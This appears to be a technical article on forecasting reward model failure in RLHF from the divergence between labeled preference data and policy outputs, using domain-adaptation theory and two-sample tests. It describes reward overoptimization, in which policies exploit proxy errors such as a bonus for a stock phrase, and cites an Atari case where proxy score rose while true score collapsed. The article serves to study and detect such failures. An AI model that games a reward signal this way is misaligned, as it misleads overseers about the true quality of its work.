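# Predicting reward model failure from the divergence between labeled data and policy outputs

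## Reward models, optimization and the two distributions

A reward model is a machine learning model that gives each response from a language model a numerical score as a substitute for a person's judgment. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models toward goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as giving helpful answers or writing faithful summaries. People compare responses two at a time, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

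This process can fail because people compare one set of responses, but training then changes the language model until it produces different ones, on which nobody has checked the reward model's scores. Both sets are easy to sample, so software can measure how far apart they are. If that distance reliably predicted when the scores would stop tracking human judgment, a developer could stop training or collect new comparisons before then.

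### From comparisons to scores

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI followed the usual steps in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They started with a language model already trained on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They showed labelers a post with two candidate summaries, asked which was better, and collected about 65,000 choices. They then trained the reward model on those choices.

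The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person choosing y₁ over y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

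Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one), averaged over the labeled pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the chosen response leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point.

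The formula uses only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) proves that adding the same amount to every score for a prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. A score of 5 therefore has no meaning by itself. Zhao also points out that scores for responses far from the labeled data are extrapolations, which matters once a policy is trained against them.

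### Optimizing the score

The policy is the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses to a prompt. It begins as a copy of the reference policy, π_ref, which in the summarization project was the model trained on human-written summaries. Stiennon and colleagues then used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples responses, scores them, and shifts probability toward the high scorers in small steps. The quantity they maximized was not the bare score but

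r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where β sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over responses y sampled from π.

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the policy favors responses that the reference policy rarely gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A divergence of 0.69 nats (log 2) means that a typical response is about twice as probable under the policy as under the reference policy. Both models give the probability of any response, so KL can be estimated without human labor by sampling responses and subtracting log probabilities.

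The policy that maximizes the penalized objective is exactly proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). With β = 0.5, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies a response's probability relative to another's by e², about 7.4. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) connects this exponential tilt to covariate shift, where the distribution of a model's inputs changes but the correct label for each input stays the same. For a reward model, the inputs are responses, and the labels are people's opinions of them.

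Best-of-N is a simpler way to optimize the same score and requires no training. The developer samples N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference policy is log N − (N−1)/N. To derive this, suppose all possible responses are ranked by score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so that the rank u of a single draw from the reference policy is uniformly distributed. The best of N draws has density N·uᴺ⁻¹ at rank u, which is also the probability ratio between best-of-N and the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over best-of-N draws. That equals log N plus (N−1) times the average of log u, which is −1/N. For N = 8 the divergence is 2.08 − 0.875 = 1.20 nats, and for N = 512 it is 5.24 nats.

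The derivation assumes that no two draws are the same response. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, showed that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is in general an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses. With N = 8, best-of-n picks the better response 255 times in 256, and the true divergence is 0.67 nats, little more than half of what the formula gives. For this model, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2 for any N. The formula is close at ordinary values of N for paragraphs of free text, where repeats are rare, but it overstates the divergence for one-word answers.

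Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reinforcement learning usually moves a policy much further from its reference policy than best-of-N does. Stiennon and colleagues' final summarization policies were 14 and 18 nats from their reference policies. By the formula, best-of-N would need about 180 million samples per prompt to reach 18 nats.

### The labeled distribution and the policy distribution

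Researchers worried about this shift before RLHF was used for chatbots. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) listed the "feedback distribution" among the main obstacles to reward modeling, because machine learning models tend to give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those they trained on. They reproduced an Atari experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in which a new agent trained against a frozen reward model. The reward model's score kept rising while the real game score collapsed.

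The labeled distribution, or source, consists of the prompts and responses that people compared. The policy distribution, or target, consists of the responses that the policy gives at a stated point in optimization. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) uses the same terms, with old preference data as the source and unlabeled responses from the latest policy as the target.

Adding more labels from the source distribution does not necessarily fix the mismatch. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers the realistic case of a reward model that cannot represent human preferences perfectly. Given unlimited labeled pairs, training finds the parameters that best fit the labeled distribution. Different parameters would generally fit the policy distribution best, so the error on the policy's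 responses persists at any sample size.

The KL divergence in the training objective compares the policy with the reference policy, which need not have produced the labeled responses. When it did, as in some experiments, the divergence measures the distance from source to target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, sampled their labeled pairs from the policy they were about to optimize, so a KL of zero meant that source and target coincided. Ackermann and colleagues' method depends on the same arrangement because it reweights each labeled pair by how much more probable both its responses have become under the current policy, which requires knowing their probabilities under the model that generated them.

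The summarization data was quite different, because Stiennon and colleagues chose which models to sample as they went along. Their published breakdown lists human-written summaries, several generations of supervised models, best-of-N samples and earlier PPO policies. Human-written summaries appear in about 44% of the final comparisons. Only 1,051 comparisons, under 2%, are between two summaries from the final 1.3-billion-parameter reference policy. Another 4,037 are between two summaries from an earlier PPO policy, whose KL from that same reference policy was already 19 nats. The final policy's KL of 18 nats is therefore weak evidence of how unfamiliar its summaries were to the reward model. They could have closely resembled the earlier PPO policy's summaries or moved equally far in another direction, and KL to the reference policy would be the same in both cases.

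When the labeled responses came from other models, the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy can understate or overstate the policy's distance from the labeled data. At the first training step it is zero, even if the reference policy's responses look nothing like the labeled ones. Later it may rise while the policy approaches the labeled data, for instance when people compared long answers from a stronger model and the policy is learning to write long answers. A developer who uses a public preference dataset often cannot compute the divergence from the labeled data directly, because the dataset contains the responses but not their probabilities under the source models, and so must estimate the distance from samples. A KL between response distributions, computed prompt by prompt, also leaves out the shift caused by new prompts.

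### What counts as failure

"The reward model failed" can describe three different events, and a forecast has to name the one it is about.

A reward model's ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs it puts in the same order as the human judge, may fall on the policy's outputs. Ranking accuracy always depends on the set of pairs used to measure it. RewardBench 2, a benchmark of a widely used type, takes its responses from 20 models and some human writers. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model built from a different model family than the policy can score well on the benchmark and still produce a poor policy in PPO training. A forecast of ranking accuracy predicts the percentage for pairs that the policy itself produced at a given checkpoint.

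Proxy reward is the score being optimized, and gold reward is what it stands in for. The gap between them may widen. In many experiments, a larger, fixed reward model replaces human judgment as the source of gold reward, so researchers can score every response without human labels. Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. Because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, they shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. They also rescaled the scores. The forecast target here is measured in reward points, so it depends on these conventions.

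Gold reward may pass its peak, after which further training raises the proxy reward but makes the responses worse. Lambert distinguishes this problem, called overoptimization, from overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data while doing worse on new data of the relevant kind. Overoptimization comes from optimizing a proxy too hard. The forecast target is the point where overoptimization begins, expressed as a KL value or a training step, for example.

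An invented example shows how far apart these events can be. A policy answers factual questions. At the start, half its answers are correct, half the correct ones are clearly explained, and half of all answers open with a greeting, with these traits unrelated to one another. The gold reward is 0 for a wrong answer, 4 for a correct but unclear one and 5 for a correct and clear one. The proxy gives 4 points for correctness, half a point for a greeting and nothing for clarity. Optimization then makes every answer correct and adds a greeting to each, while the share of correct answers that are clear stays at half.

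| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 100% |
| Answers with a greeting | 50% | 100% |
| Average proxy reward | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Average gold reward | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Ranking accuracy on the policy's outputs (ties count half) | 90% | 50% |

Ranking accuracy falls to chance because the easy pairs are gone. At the start, four out of five pairs of unequal quality contain one wrong answer and one correct one, which the proxy always ranks correctly. By the end, the answers differ only in clarity. Yet gold reward has doubled without ever falling, and proxy and gold rewards agree on average at both the start and the end. An alarm based on ranking accuracy would therefore have interrupted a successful run.

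Now suppose people dislike the greeting and take off one point for it. If the policy follows the exponential formula as β shrinks, average gold reward rises from 1.75 to about 3.8 as the wrong answers disappear, then falls to 3.5 as the greeting spreads. An error that the optimizer can exploit produces this peak, and a count of misordered pairs does not distinguish such errors from others.

Theory and experiment support the distinction. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyzed a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. In this setting, a wrong score does little harm if it is below the policy's average score or if the response was initially very improbable. Some errors even help, since a low score for a mediocre response can keep the policy from settling on it. They then trained four small language models against 13 reward models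 each. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even for versions of accuracy that discount harmless errors. They computed accuracy before training, not on the policy's later outputs, so the correlations show how well initial accuracy predicts the gain but not what happens when accuracy falls during a run.

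### Why a forecast without new labels

The direct way to detect any of these failures is to ask people to judge the policy's current responses. Some tasks, unlike open-ended writing, have an answer key that can replace these human judgments. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used one to check the reward on all 25,600 responses that a small policy produced in each training run, and found that the gap between reward and true accuracy stayed flat.

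Human labels are expensive. The summarization training set took thousands of labeler hours, and Gao and colleagues used a gold model because measuring preferences precisely with people was too expensive. An accuracy near 70%, estimated from 1,000 comparisons, has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a three-point drop between two checkpoints would be hard to distinguish from noise. The policy also keeps changing while labelers work. Leike and colleagues proposed collecting feedback continuously during training, which addresses the shift but requires the developer to keep paying for labels. Ackermann and colleagues say they reweight old comparisons because new ones are expensive and slow to collect.

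A forecast of reward model failure would let a lab save its labeling budget for the checkpoints where failure is likely. The lab already has the data for such a forecast during any run: the old comparisons, fresh unlabeled responses, and the proxy's score for each. Learning theorists have long studied what can be inferred from such data about a model's error on a new distribution, often using distances like the H-divergence, which measures only differences that a given class of classifiers can detect.

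## What domain-adaptation bounds say about a reward model

Domain adaptation is the part of learning theory that studies models trained on labeled examples from one distribution and used on another. Its best-known theorems bound a model's error on the new distribution by the sum of its error on the old one, a distance between the two distributions that can be measured without new labels, and a remainder. Applied to a reward model, such a theorem would bound what Zhao calls the reward-model generalization gap, which is the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on the comparison data and on the optimized policy's responses.

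### The theorem and its proof

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard theorem for models that answer yes or no. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from existing users' email and then serves a new user. A hypothesis h is a model that gives each input the label 0 or 1. The class H contains every hypothesis that training could produce, such as all linear classifiers on a fixed set of features. The source error ε_S(h) is the probability that h mislabels an input from the source distribution, and the target error ε_T(h) is the same probability for the target. For every h in H,

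ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

The middle term is a restricted form of total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. Total variation would also yield a valid bound, but no finite sample is enough to estimate it for arbitrary distributions, and it counts differences that could never cause a model in H to make a mistake. The H-divergence looks only at events that a model in H can pick out:

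d_H(S, T) = 2 · max over h in H of |Pr_S[h(x) = 1] − Pr_T[h(x) = 1]|.

For each pair of models h and h′ in H, the class HΔH contains a classifier that outputs 1 exactly where h and h′ disagree. The HΔH-divergence is the divergence computed with this class, so half of it is the largest change, from source to target, in how often two models in H disagree. If two models in H disagree on 5% of source inputs and 30% of target inputs, half the divergence is at least 0.25.

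The choice of H heavily affects the result. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) describes the two extremes. If H contains only the two constant functions, the H-divergence between any two distributions is zero. If H contains every possible function, the H-divergence is total variation again, apart from the factor of 2.

The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single model in H achieves on the two distributions together:

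λ = min over h in H of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)].

Among the models in the class, h* has the lowest combined error on the source and target distributions, and λ is that error. When λ is large, no model in the class does well on both, so a low source error is no reason to expect a low target error.

The proof takes three steps. If h gives the wrong label to an input, then either h* is also wrong there or h and h* disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most ε_T(h*) plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target inputs. Both models belong to H, so their rate of disagreement on the source is within ½ d_HΔH of that. And on the source they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding up,

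ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T),

and the two errors of h* sum to λ. Labels enter the proof only through the errors of h and h*. The divergence compares models with one another, which is why unlabeled inputs are enough to estimate it.

Estimating the divergence from samples adds another term to the bound. With m inputs from each distribution, the term is 4√[(2d log 2m + log(2/δ))/m], and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The VC dimension of H, d, is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In Ben-David and colleagues' experiments with sentiment classifiers, d was 1,601, and they had 5,000 to 6,000 unlabeled reviews per product type. The extra term is then about 9, although the error being bounded cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 98 million reviews of each type. Ben-David and colleagues left it out of their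 calculations and did not present the result as a numerical guarantee.

### The discrepancy distance

A year earlier, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, had extended the idea beyond yes-or-no labels. Let L_S(h, h′) be the average loss between the predictions of two models on source inputs, and L_T(h, h′) the same on target inputs. The discrepancy distance is

disc(S, T) = max over h, h′ in H of |L_S(h, h′) − L_T(h, h′)|.

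With 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, the discrepancy distance equals half the HΔH-divergence. It is also defined for regression losses such as powers of |a − b|, and Mansour and colleagues prove that it can be estimated from samples when the loss is bounded and H is not too complex.

Their error bound uses two reference models: h_S, the best in H for the source, and h_T, the best for the target. Writing f for the true labels on the target,

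L_T(h, f) ≤ L_T(h_T, f) + L_S(h, h_S) + disc(S, T) + L_S(h_S, h_T).

Mohri gives a short proof in *Domain Adaptation*, lecture slides that share the paper's title. On the target, the loss between h and f is at most the loss between h and h_T plus the loss between h_T and f. Measuring the loss between h and h_T on the source instead changes it by at most the discrepancy. On the source, that loss is at most the loss between h and h_S plus the loss between h_S and h_T, which are the two remaining terms of the bound.

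Each detour relies on the triangle inequality, so the theorem requires a symmetric loss that obeys it. The 0-1 loss and absolute error qualify, but squared error does not. The squared error between predictions of 0 and 2 is 4, while the squared errors from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. For squared and hinge losses, Mansour and colleagues prove separate results that apply to kernel methods such as support vector machines. Those results limit how much a model's loss on any one input changes if it trains on the source instead of the target.

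Neither bound is always smaller than the other. If H contains a single model whose error is e on both distributions, the older bound, which uses λ, gives 3e plus the distance, while the newer bound of Mansour and colleagues gives e plus the distance. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) describes this factor of 3 as a drawback of the older bound. It adds that the newer bound depends on the best models for both distributions, which nobody can estimate without target labels.

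### Translating the bounds to preference pairs

When the theorem is applied to a reward model, each input is a prompt with two responses, (x, y₁, y₂), and its label is 1 if the judge prefers y₁. A reward model r predicts 1 if r(x, y₁) > r(x, y₂), and its error is one minus its ranking accuracy. H contains every ordering that reward models of the chosen architecture can produce. The source is the distribution of labeled pairs, and the target is the distribution of prompts with two responses from the policy at some checkpoint.

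Half the HΔH-divergence is the largest possible change in how often two reward models order a pair differently when policy pairs replace labeled pairs. λ is the smallest possible sum of a single reward model's ranking errors on labeled pairs and on policy pairs. *Learning List-Level Domain-Invariant Representations for Ranking* (2022) extends this kind of bound from classification to ranking longer lists.

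The Bradley-Terry log loss, which developers minimize, cannot replace ranking error here. To compare two models with it, one has to average the first model's loss over the second model's predicted choices. Suppose the first model gives y₁ a 1% chance of winning and the second gives it 99%. The loss is 4.56. If a third model gives 50%, the loss from the first to the third is 2.31 and from the third to the second is 0.69. These add up to only 3.00, which violates the triangle inequality. The loss is not symmetric either, since swapping the roles of the 1% and 50% models changes it from 2.31 to 0.69. It is also unbounded, unlike the losses for which Mansour and colleagues can estimate the discrepancy.

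The distance tends to be larger between pairs of responses than between single responses. If the total variation between the policy's responses and the labeled ones is t, and each pair consists of two independent draws, the total variation between pairs can be as large as 2t − t². For example, a total variation of 0.3 between single responses can become 0.51 between pairs.

Human disagreement causes a more serious problem. Suppose that in every pair, 80% of people prefer the more popular response. A perfect ranker still disagrees with 20% of individual choices on each distribution, so λ is at least 0.40. The bound on its target error is then at least 0.60, even when source and target are identical. The bound of Mansour and colleagues includes this noise once instead of three times and gives 0.20 for the same ranker. Defining the correct label as the majority's preference fixes the bound that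 uses λ, but it requires several judgments per pair. A gold reward model avoids the problem if it orders each pair the same way every time.

### How soon the bound reaches chance

A reward model that orders 75% of labeled pairs correctly has a source error of 0.25. Guessing would give an error of 0.5, so the bound permits ranking no better than guessing once half the divergence plus λ reaches 0.25. If the best available reward model is wrong on 5% of pairs from each distribution, λ is 0.10, and half the divergence only has to reach 0.15. It does so if any two available reward models disagree on 20% of labeled pairs and 35% of policy pairs.

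Very little optimization is enough to do this. Suppose the labeled responses came from the reference policy and the target is best-of-2, the weakest form of best-of-N. Suppose also that a second reward model agrees with the proxy except when both responses are in the proxy's top half for the prompt, where it reverses their order. Two responses from the reference policy are both in the top half with probability 1/4. A best-of-2 response is in the top half with probability 3/4, so two of them are both there with probability 9/16. The rate of disagreement between the two models therefore rises from 0.25 to 0.56. Half the divergence is at least the difference, 0.31, and the bound is at least 0.56 even if λ is zero.

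The KL divergence of best-of-2 from the reference policy is only 0.19 nats, a tiny fraction of the KL that Stiennon and colleagues' summarization policies reached. The calculation assumes that the architecture can represent the second reward model, which is plausible for a large neural network. A more rigid architecture would make the divergence in the bound smaller, but it would also offer fewer models that might fit both distributions, so λ could not be lower.

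### Why λ needs target labels

Computing λ requires the target error of h*. Ben-David and colleagues concede that anyone with enough target labels to measure it would not need to adapt a source model. For their sentiment task, they assumed that λ was negligible because a classifier that knows which words are positive and which are negative should work for any kind of product. A reward model's developer could similarly argue that people value accuracy and clarity in every response, but the developer does not know whether one reward model can judge both the labeled responses and the policy's responses well.

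*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines which assumptions guarantee success for a learner that has labeled source data and unlabeled target data. It considers a small divergence, a small λ, and covariate shift, under which the correct label for each input stays the same. A small divergence and a small λ are sufficient together. If either is missing, no learning algorithm can guarantee success, even under covariate shift and however much data it has.

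Their construction for the case without a small λ places 2,000 points on a line, alternating between source and target, so that each distribution gets 1,000. The models are thresholds, which output 1 below some cutoff and 0 above it, so two of them disagree on an interval. The shares of source and target points in any interval differ by at most 0.001, which is half the divergence. Every source point is labeled 0 and every target point 1, so the model that always outputs 0 has no source error and a target error of 1. Covariate shift holds trivially, because no point belongs to both distributions.

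The proof then uses two possible worlds with the same source labels. Each target point has the label 1 in one world and 0 in the other. The learner receives identical data in both worlds. Whatever model it produces, the target errors in the two worlds add up to 1, so the error is at least one half in one of them.

The argument applies to alarms as well as learners. Without fresh labels, an alarm receives the same inputs in both worlds, so it gives the same reading. Yet if the reward model's target error is 0.25 in one world, it is 0.75 in the other. Assuming covariate shift helps little with long responses, because a policy hardly ever reproduces a labeled response word for word. Any forecast made without fresh labels therefore depends on an assumption about how human preferences carry over from old responses to new ones.

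Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy*, reply that such results are worst cases and that adaptation often works under favorable conditions. They point to a later counterexample in which even the best model is wrong on half of the source data, so a model could learn nothing from the labels. That objection does not apply to the alternating points, where the class contains a model with zero error on the source and another with almost none on the target. But real human preferences are unlikely to reverse between neighboring responses. The impossibility results rule out a guarantee for every conceivable pattern of preference, but they don't establish how well a forecast would do on the patterns people actually have.

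The bound still needs λ even when the measured distance is zero. In a counterexample by Zhao and colleagues, source inputs lie between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½, and target inputs lie between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. A model that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½ is perfect on both, so λ is zero. Now suppose a network first converts inputs to features by adding 1 to the source inputs and subtracting 1 from the target inputs. Both sets of features are uniform between 0 and 1, so no test can tell them apart, but their labels are opposite. Every model built on these features has source and target errors that sum to 1, so λ rises from 0 to 1. The same problem can affect any alarm that measures distance on a reward model's internal activations, because the activations may have merged responses that people would judge differently.

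Two later bounds appear to avoid λ. Zhao and colleagues replace it with the difference between the two distributions' labeling rules, which would be zero for a reward model if people's opinion of a response does not depend on which model wrote it. That difference is also zero for the alternating points, so the new bound would limit the target error there to 0.001, when it is actually 1. This bound can hold only if H contains people's true labeling rule, and Ackermann and colleagues started from the premise that a realistic reward model cannot represent that rule exactly.

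The other bound applies directly to reward models. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* measures error as the average of σ(score of the rejected response − score of the preferred one). It limits the target error to the source error plus K/2 times the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other. K limits how quickly the reward can change between similar responses. This bound also assumes that people judge similar pairs of responses similarly. If they prefer a to b in the labeled data but reverse that preference for two target responses almost identical to a and b, a reward model that learned the first preference gets the target pair wrong even though the distance is tiny.

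The experiments in that paper give some idea of how much reducing the distance helps by itself. The method trains a reward model on source labels while making its internal representations of source and target responses more alike. In one test, the source was short fragments of argument and the target was full student essays. The method raised the correlation between the model's scores and human ratings of the essays from 0.516 to 0.577. A model trained on ratings of the essays reached 0.857, so the method gave less than a fifth of the improvement that those ratings did.

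### From a bound to a forecast

An upper bound on error can rise a lot without the error itself changing. In the best-of-2 example, the bound passes 0.5 after almost no optimization, regardless of the reward model's actual error, so an alarm set at that threshold would stop every run at the start. Because every term in the sum is at least zero, the bound also never falls below the source error, even when the policy moves toward responses that the reward model ranks more accurately.

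Another pair of cases from Ben-David and colleagues' impossibility paper shows how little we can infer about the outcome from the bound. Source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, target inputs are uniform between 0.99 and 1, and the models are again thresholds. Source labels are 0 for inputs between 0.97 and 0.99, and 1 for all other inputs. The model with the lowest source error has its cutoff at 0.97. Its source error is 0.01, and it outputs 0 for every target input.

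| | Target labels all 1 | Target labels all 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Half the HΔH-divergence | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| λ | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Bound on target error | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Actual target error | 1 | 0 |

Even knowing λ is not enough to tell whether the model fails completely or succeeds completely. Importance weighting, which gives more weight to labeled examples that resemble the target, fixes the model if it was failing but ruins it if it was succeeding.

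The divergence is also a maximum over all pairs of models in the class. Cortes and colleagues call this too conservative, since the maximum may come from models that training would never select. A finer version replaces one of the two models with the true labels, but estimating it requires those labels. Disagreement discrepancy, a more recent variant, fixes one of the two as the model in use.

Even that variant doesn't distinguish shifts toward the reward model's mistakes from other shifts of the same size. Optimization favors responses that the reward model overrates because it selects for high scores, and a score can be high either because the response is good or because the reward model is wrong about it. A change in the topics that users ask about has no particular tendency to favor such responses. Suppose that gold reward and the reward model's error are independent across responses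 and normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 3 points above average is then, on average, 1.5 points better than average and 1.5 points overrated. A random shift of the same size would leave the average error at zero.

Ranking error is also the wrong measure for some failures. In the earlier question-answering example, it rose while gold reward doubled. Gold reward can also collapse while target error is zero. A reward model could rank ordinary responses perfectly but add a large bonus for a meaningless stock phrase. After optimization, every response contains the phrase, and people dislike all of them. The bonus cancels when both responses in a pair contain the phrase, so the reward model may still rank the policy's pairs perfectly. Pairing each policy response with one from the reference policy would expose the fault, and the theorem applies equally well to those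 pairs.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the gap between the policy's average proxy reward and its average true reward, assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The gap is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on the labeled distribution times √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the policy distribution from the labeled one. If the labeled responses came from the reference policy and the root-mean-square error is 0.1, the limit is 0.21 for best-of-8 and reaches 1, the full range of the reward, at best-of-200. This gap is the right quantity to bound, but the bound is only an upper limit and ignores whether errors are positive or negative. Tang and colleagues also note that the squared error it depends on normally can't be determined from pairwise choices.

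Defenders of the approach can answer that a forecast only needs a distance that increases with error, even if the bound itself is inaccurate. Early experiments give this some support. In *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive product reviews from negative ones and tested them on clothing reviews. The training data mixed 2,500 labeled reviews of another product type with 1,000 clothing reviews in varying proportions. They estimated each product type's distance from clothing by training a classifier to tell the two apart, which gave 0.78 for books, 0.715 for DVDs, 0.447 for electronics and 0.336 for kitchen appliances. The distances for books and DVDs are too large for the bound to give a useful error estimate, but the more distant sources did produce higher errors.

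These results cover four shifts in one task, chosen as a case where λ should be small. A slightly earlier experiment was less favorable. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues used financial news to train a program that labels words by part of speech, then tested it on biomedical abstracts, using three ways of turning words into features. The distance in this experiment ranges from 0 to 2.

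| Features | Training loss on the source | Distance | Error on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Features learned from both domains | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The original features had almost the largest possible distance and less than half the error of the random projection. Adding the training loss to the distance, as the bound does, still ranks the two in the wrong order. The paper's text describes the random projection as the better of the two, which contradicts its table. The comparison changes the features and keeps the shift fixed, whereas an alarm on a training run would keep the reward model fixed and measure the shift as it grows. The source error would then be constant, which removes one cause of misordering, but λ could still change between checkpoints.

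Experiments are therefore needed to test whether distance ranks real policy shifts correctly, and some tests are too easy. Within a single run, the distance usually grows as training continues, so it will correlate with any failure that appears late, as would the number of training steps. A more demanding test is to compare separate runs at the same step or KL divergence and check whether the run with the larger distance has the less reliable reward model.

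## Estimating the divergence from samples

To compare runs in this way, a developer must measure the distance between the labeled responses and the policy's. A classifier or a kernel can do this from the text alone. If two models can also give the probability of each response, the developer can estimate a KL divergence. These methods often give conflicting estimates of how far a policy has moved, and some of the estimates barely change once the two sets of responses are easy to tell apart.

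### The classifier two-sample test

A two-sample test checks whether two samples came from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a version that needs only a classifier. The developer takes equal numbers of labeled responses and policy responses, and marks the labeled ones 0 and the policy's 1. The developer then shuffles them together, splits them into training and held-out parts, trains a classifier on the training part to predict the mark, and measures its accuracy on the held-out part.

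If the two distributions are identical, the text contains no information about the mark, and each held-out prediction has a 50% chance of being right. The accuracy on n held-out responses is then approximately normal, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n).

For n = 1,000, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points. The test is one-sided, so at the usual 5% level it rejects equality when accuracy exceeds about 52.6%. An accuracy of 53% is therefore significant, even though a classifier that accurate has found little difference between the samples. With 100,000 held-out responses, 50.3% would be enough. Small samples can miss a real difference. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the test's power, a classifier with a true accuracy of 53% produces a significant result only about 60% of the time with 1,000 held-out responses, and over 99% of the time with 5,000.

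A significant result therefore doesn't mean a large shift. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to distinguish two sets of responses from the same Llama model. For one set, the model always chose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), and for the other it sampled tokens according to their probabilities. The classifier reached 59.6% accuracy. With 2,000 held-out responses, the number they used when comparing two models, that is more than eight standard errors above chance. Few developers would expect a reward model to fail because of this change.

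Accuracy can be misleading when the sample sizes are unequal. If a lab has 65,000 labeled responses and only 2,000 from the current checkpoint, a classifier that calls everything "labeled" is right 97% of the time. Hediger, Michel and Näf (2019), in *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing*, compute the error separately for each source and average the two, which gives this useless classifier an error of 50%. They also prove that the classifier with the fewest total errors can miss a real difference when the samples are unequal. With these numbers, that classifier attributes a response to the policy only if the response is over 32 times as probable under the policy as in the labeled data. Moving the classifier's cutoff solves this.

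Hediger and colleagues also avoid choosing a split. They use a random forest, a collection of decision trees each trained on a random resample of the data. Each response is left out of the training data for about a third of the trees, so those trees can be tested on it. The normal formula doesn't apply to the resulting error, so they shuffle the marks many times, retrain each time, and count how often the error is at least as low as with the real marks. Repeated retraining takes little compute for a random forest but a lot for a classifier built on a large language model.

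### The proxy A-distance

The proxy A-distance turns the classifier's error into a distance:

proxy A-distance = 2(1 − 2 × classifier error).

The distance is 0 for a classifier at chance and 2 for a perfect one. An accuracy of 53% gives 0.12. With 1,000 held-out responses, the 95% confidence interval for that distance runs from about 0 to 0.24, and reporting the interval is more informative than just calling the result "significant". In the part-of-speech experiment described earlier, the distance of 1.796 for the original features means the classifier correctly identified the source of about 95% of its inputs.

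The formula follows from the definition of the H-divergence. Let h output 1 when it attributes a response to the policy. With the two sources weighted equally, twice its error is Pr_S[h = 1] + Pr_T[h = 0]. Therefore

1 − 2 × error = Pr_T[h = 1] − Pr_S[h = 1],

and doubling this gives the quantity that the H-divergence maximizes over all classifiers in H. If training found the best classifier in H, the proxy A-distance would equal the H-divergence, apart from sampling error.

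Training generally doesn't find the best classifier, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is computationally intractable in general. Their estimate is therefore a lower bound on the H-divergence, which is a lower bound on the HΔH-divergence in their theorem, whereas the theorem requires an upper bound. A high estimate is good evidence that the distributions differ, but a low one may only mean that the classifier is weak.

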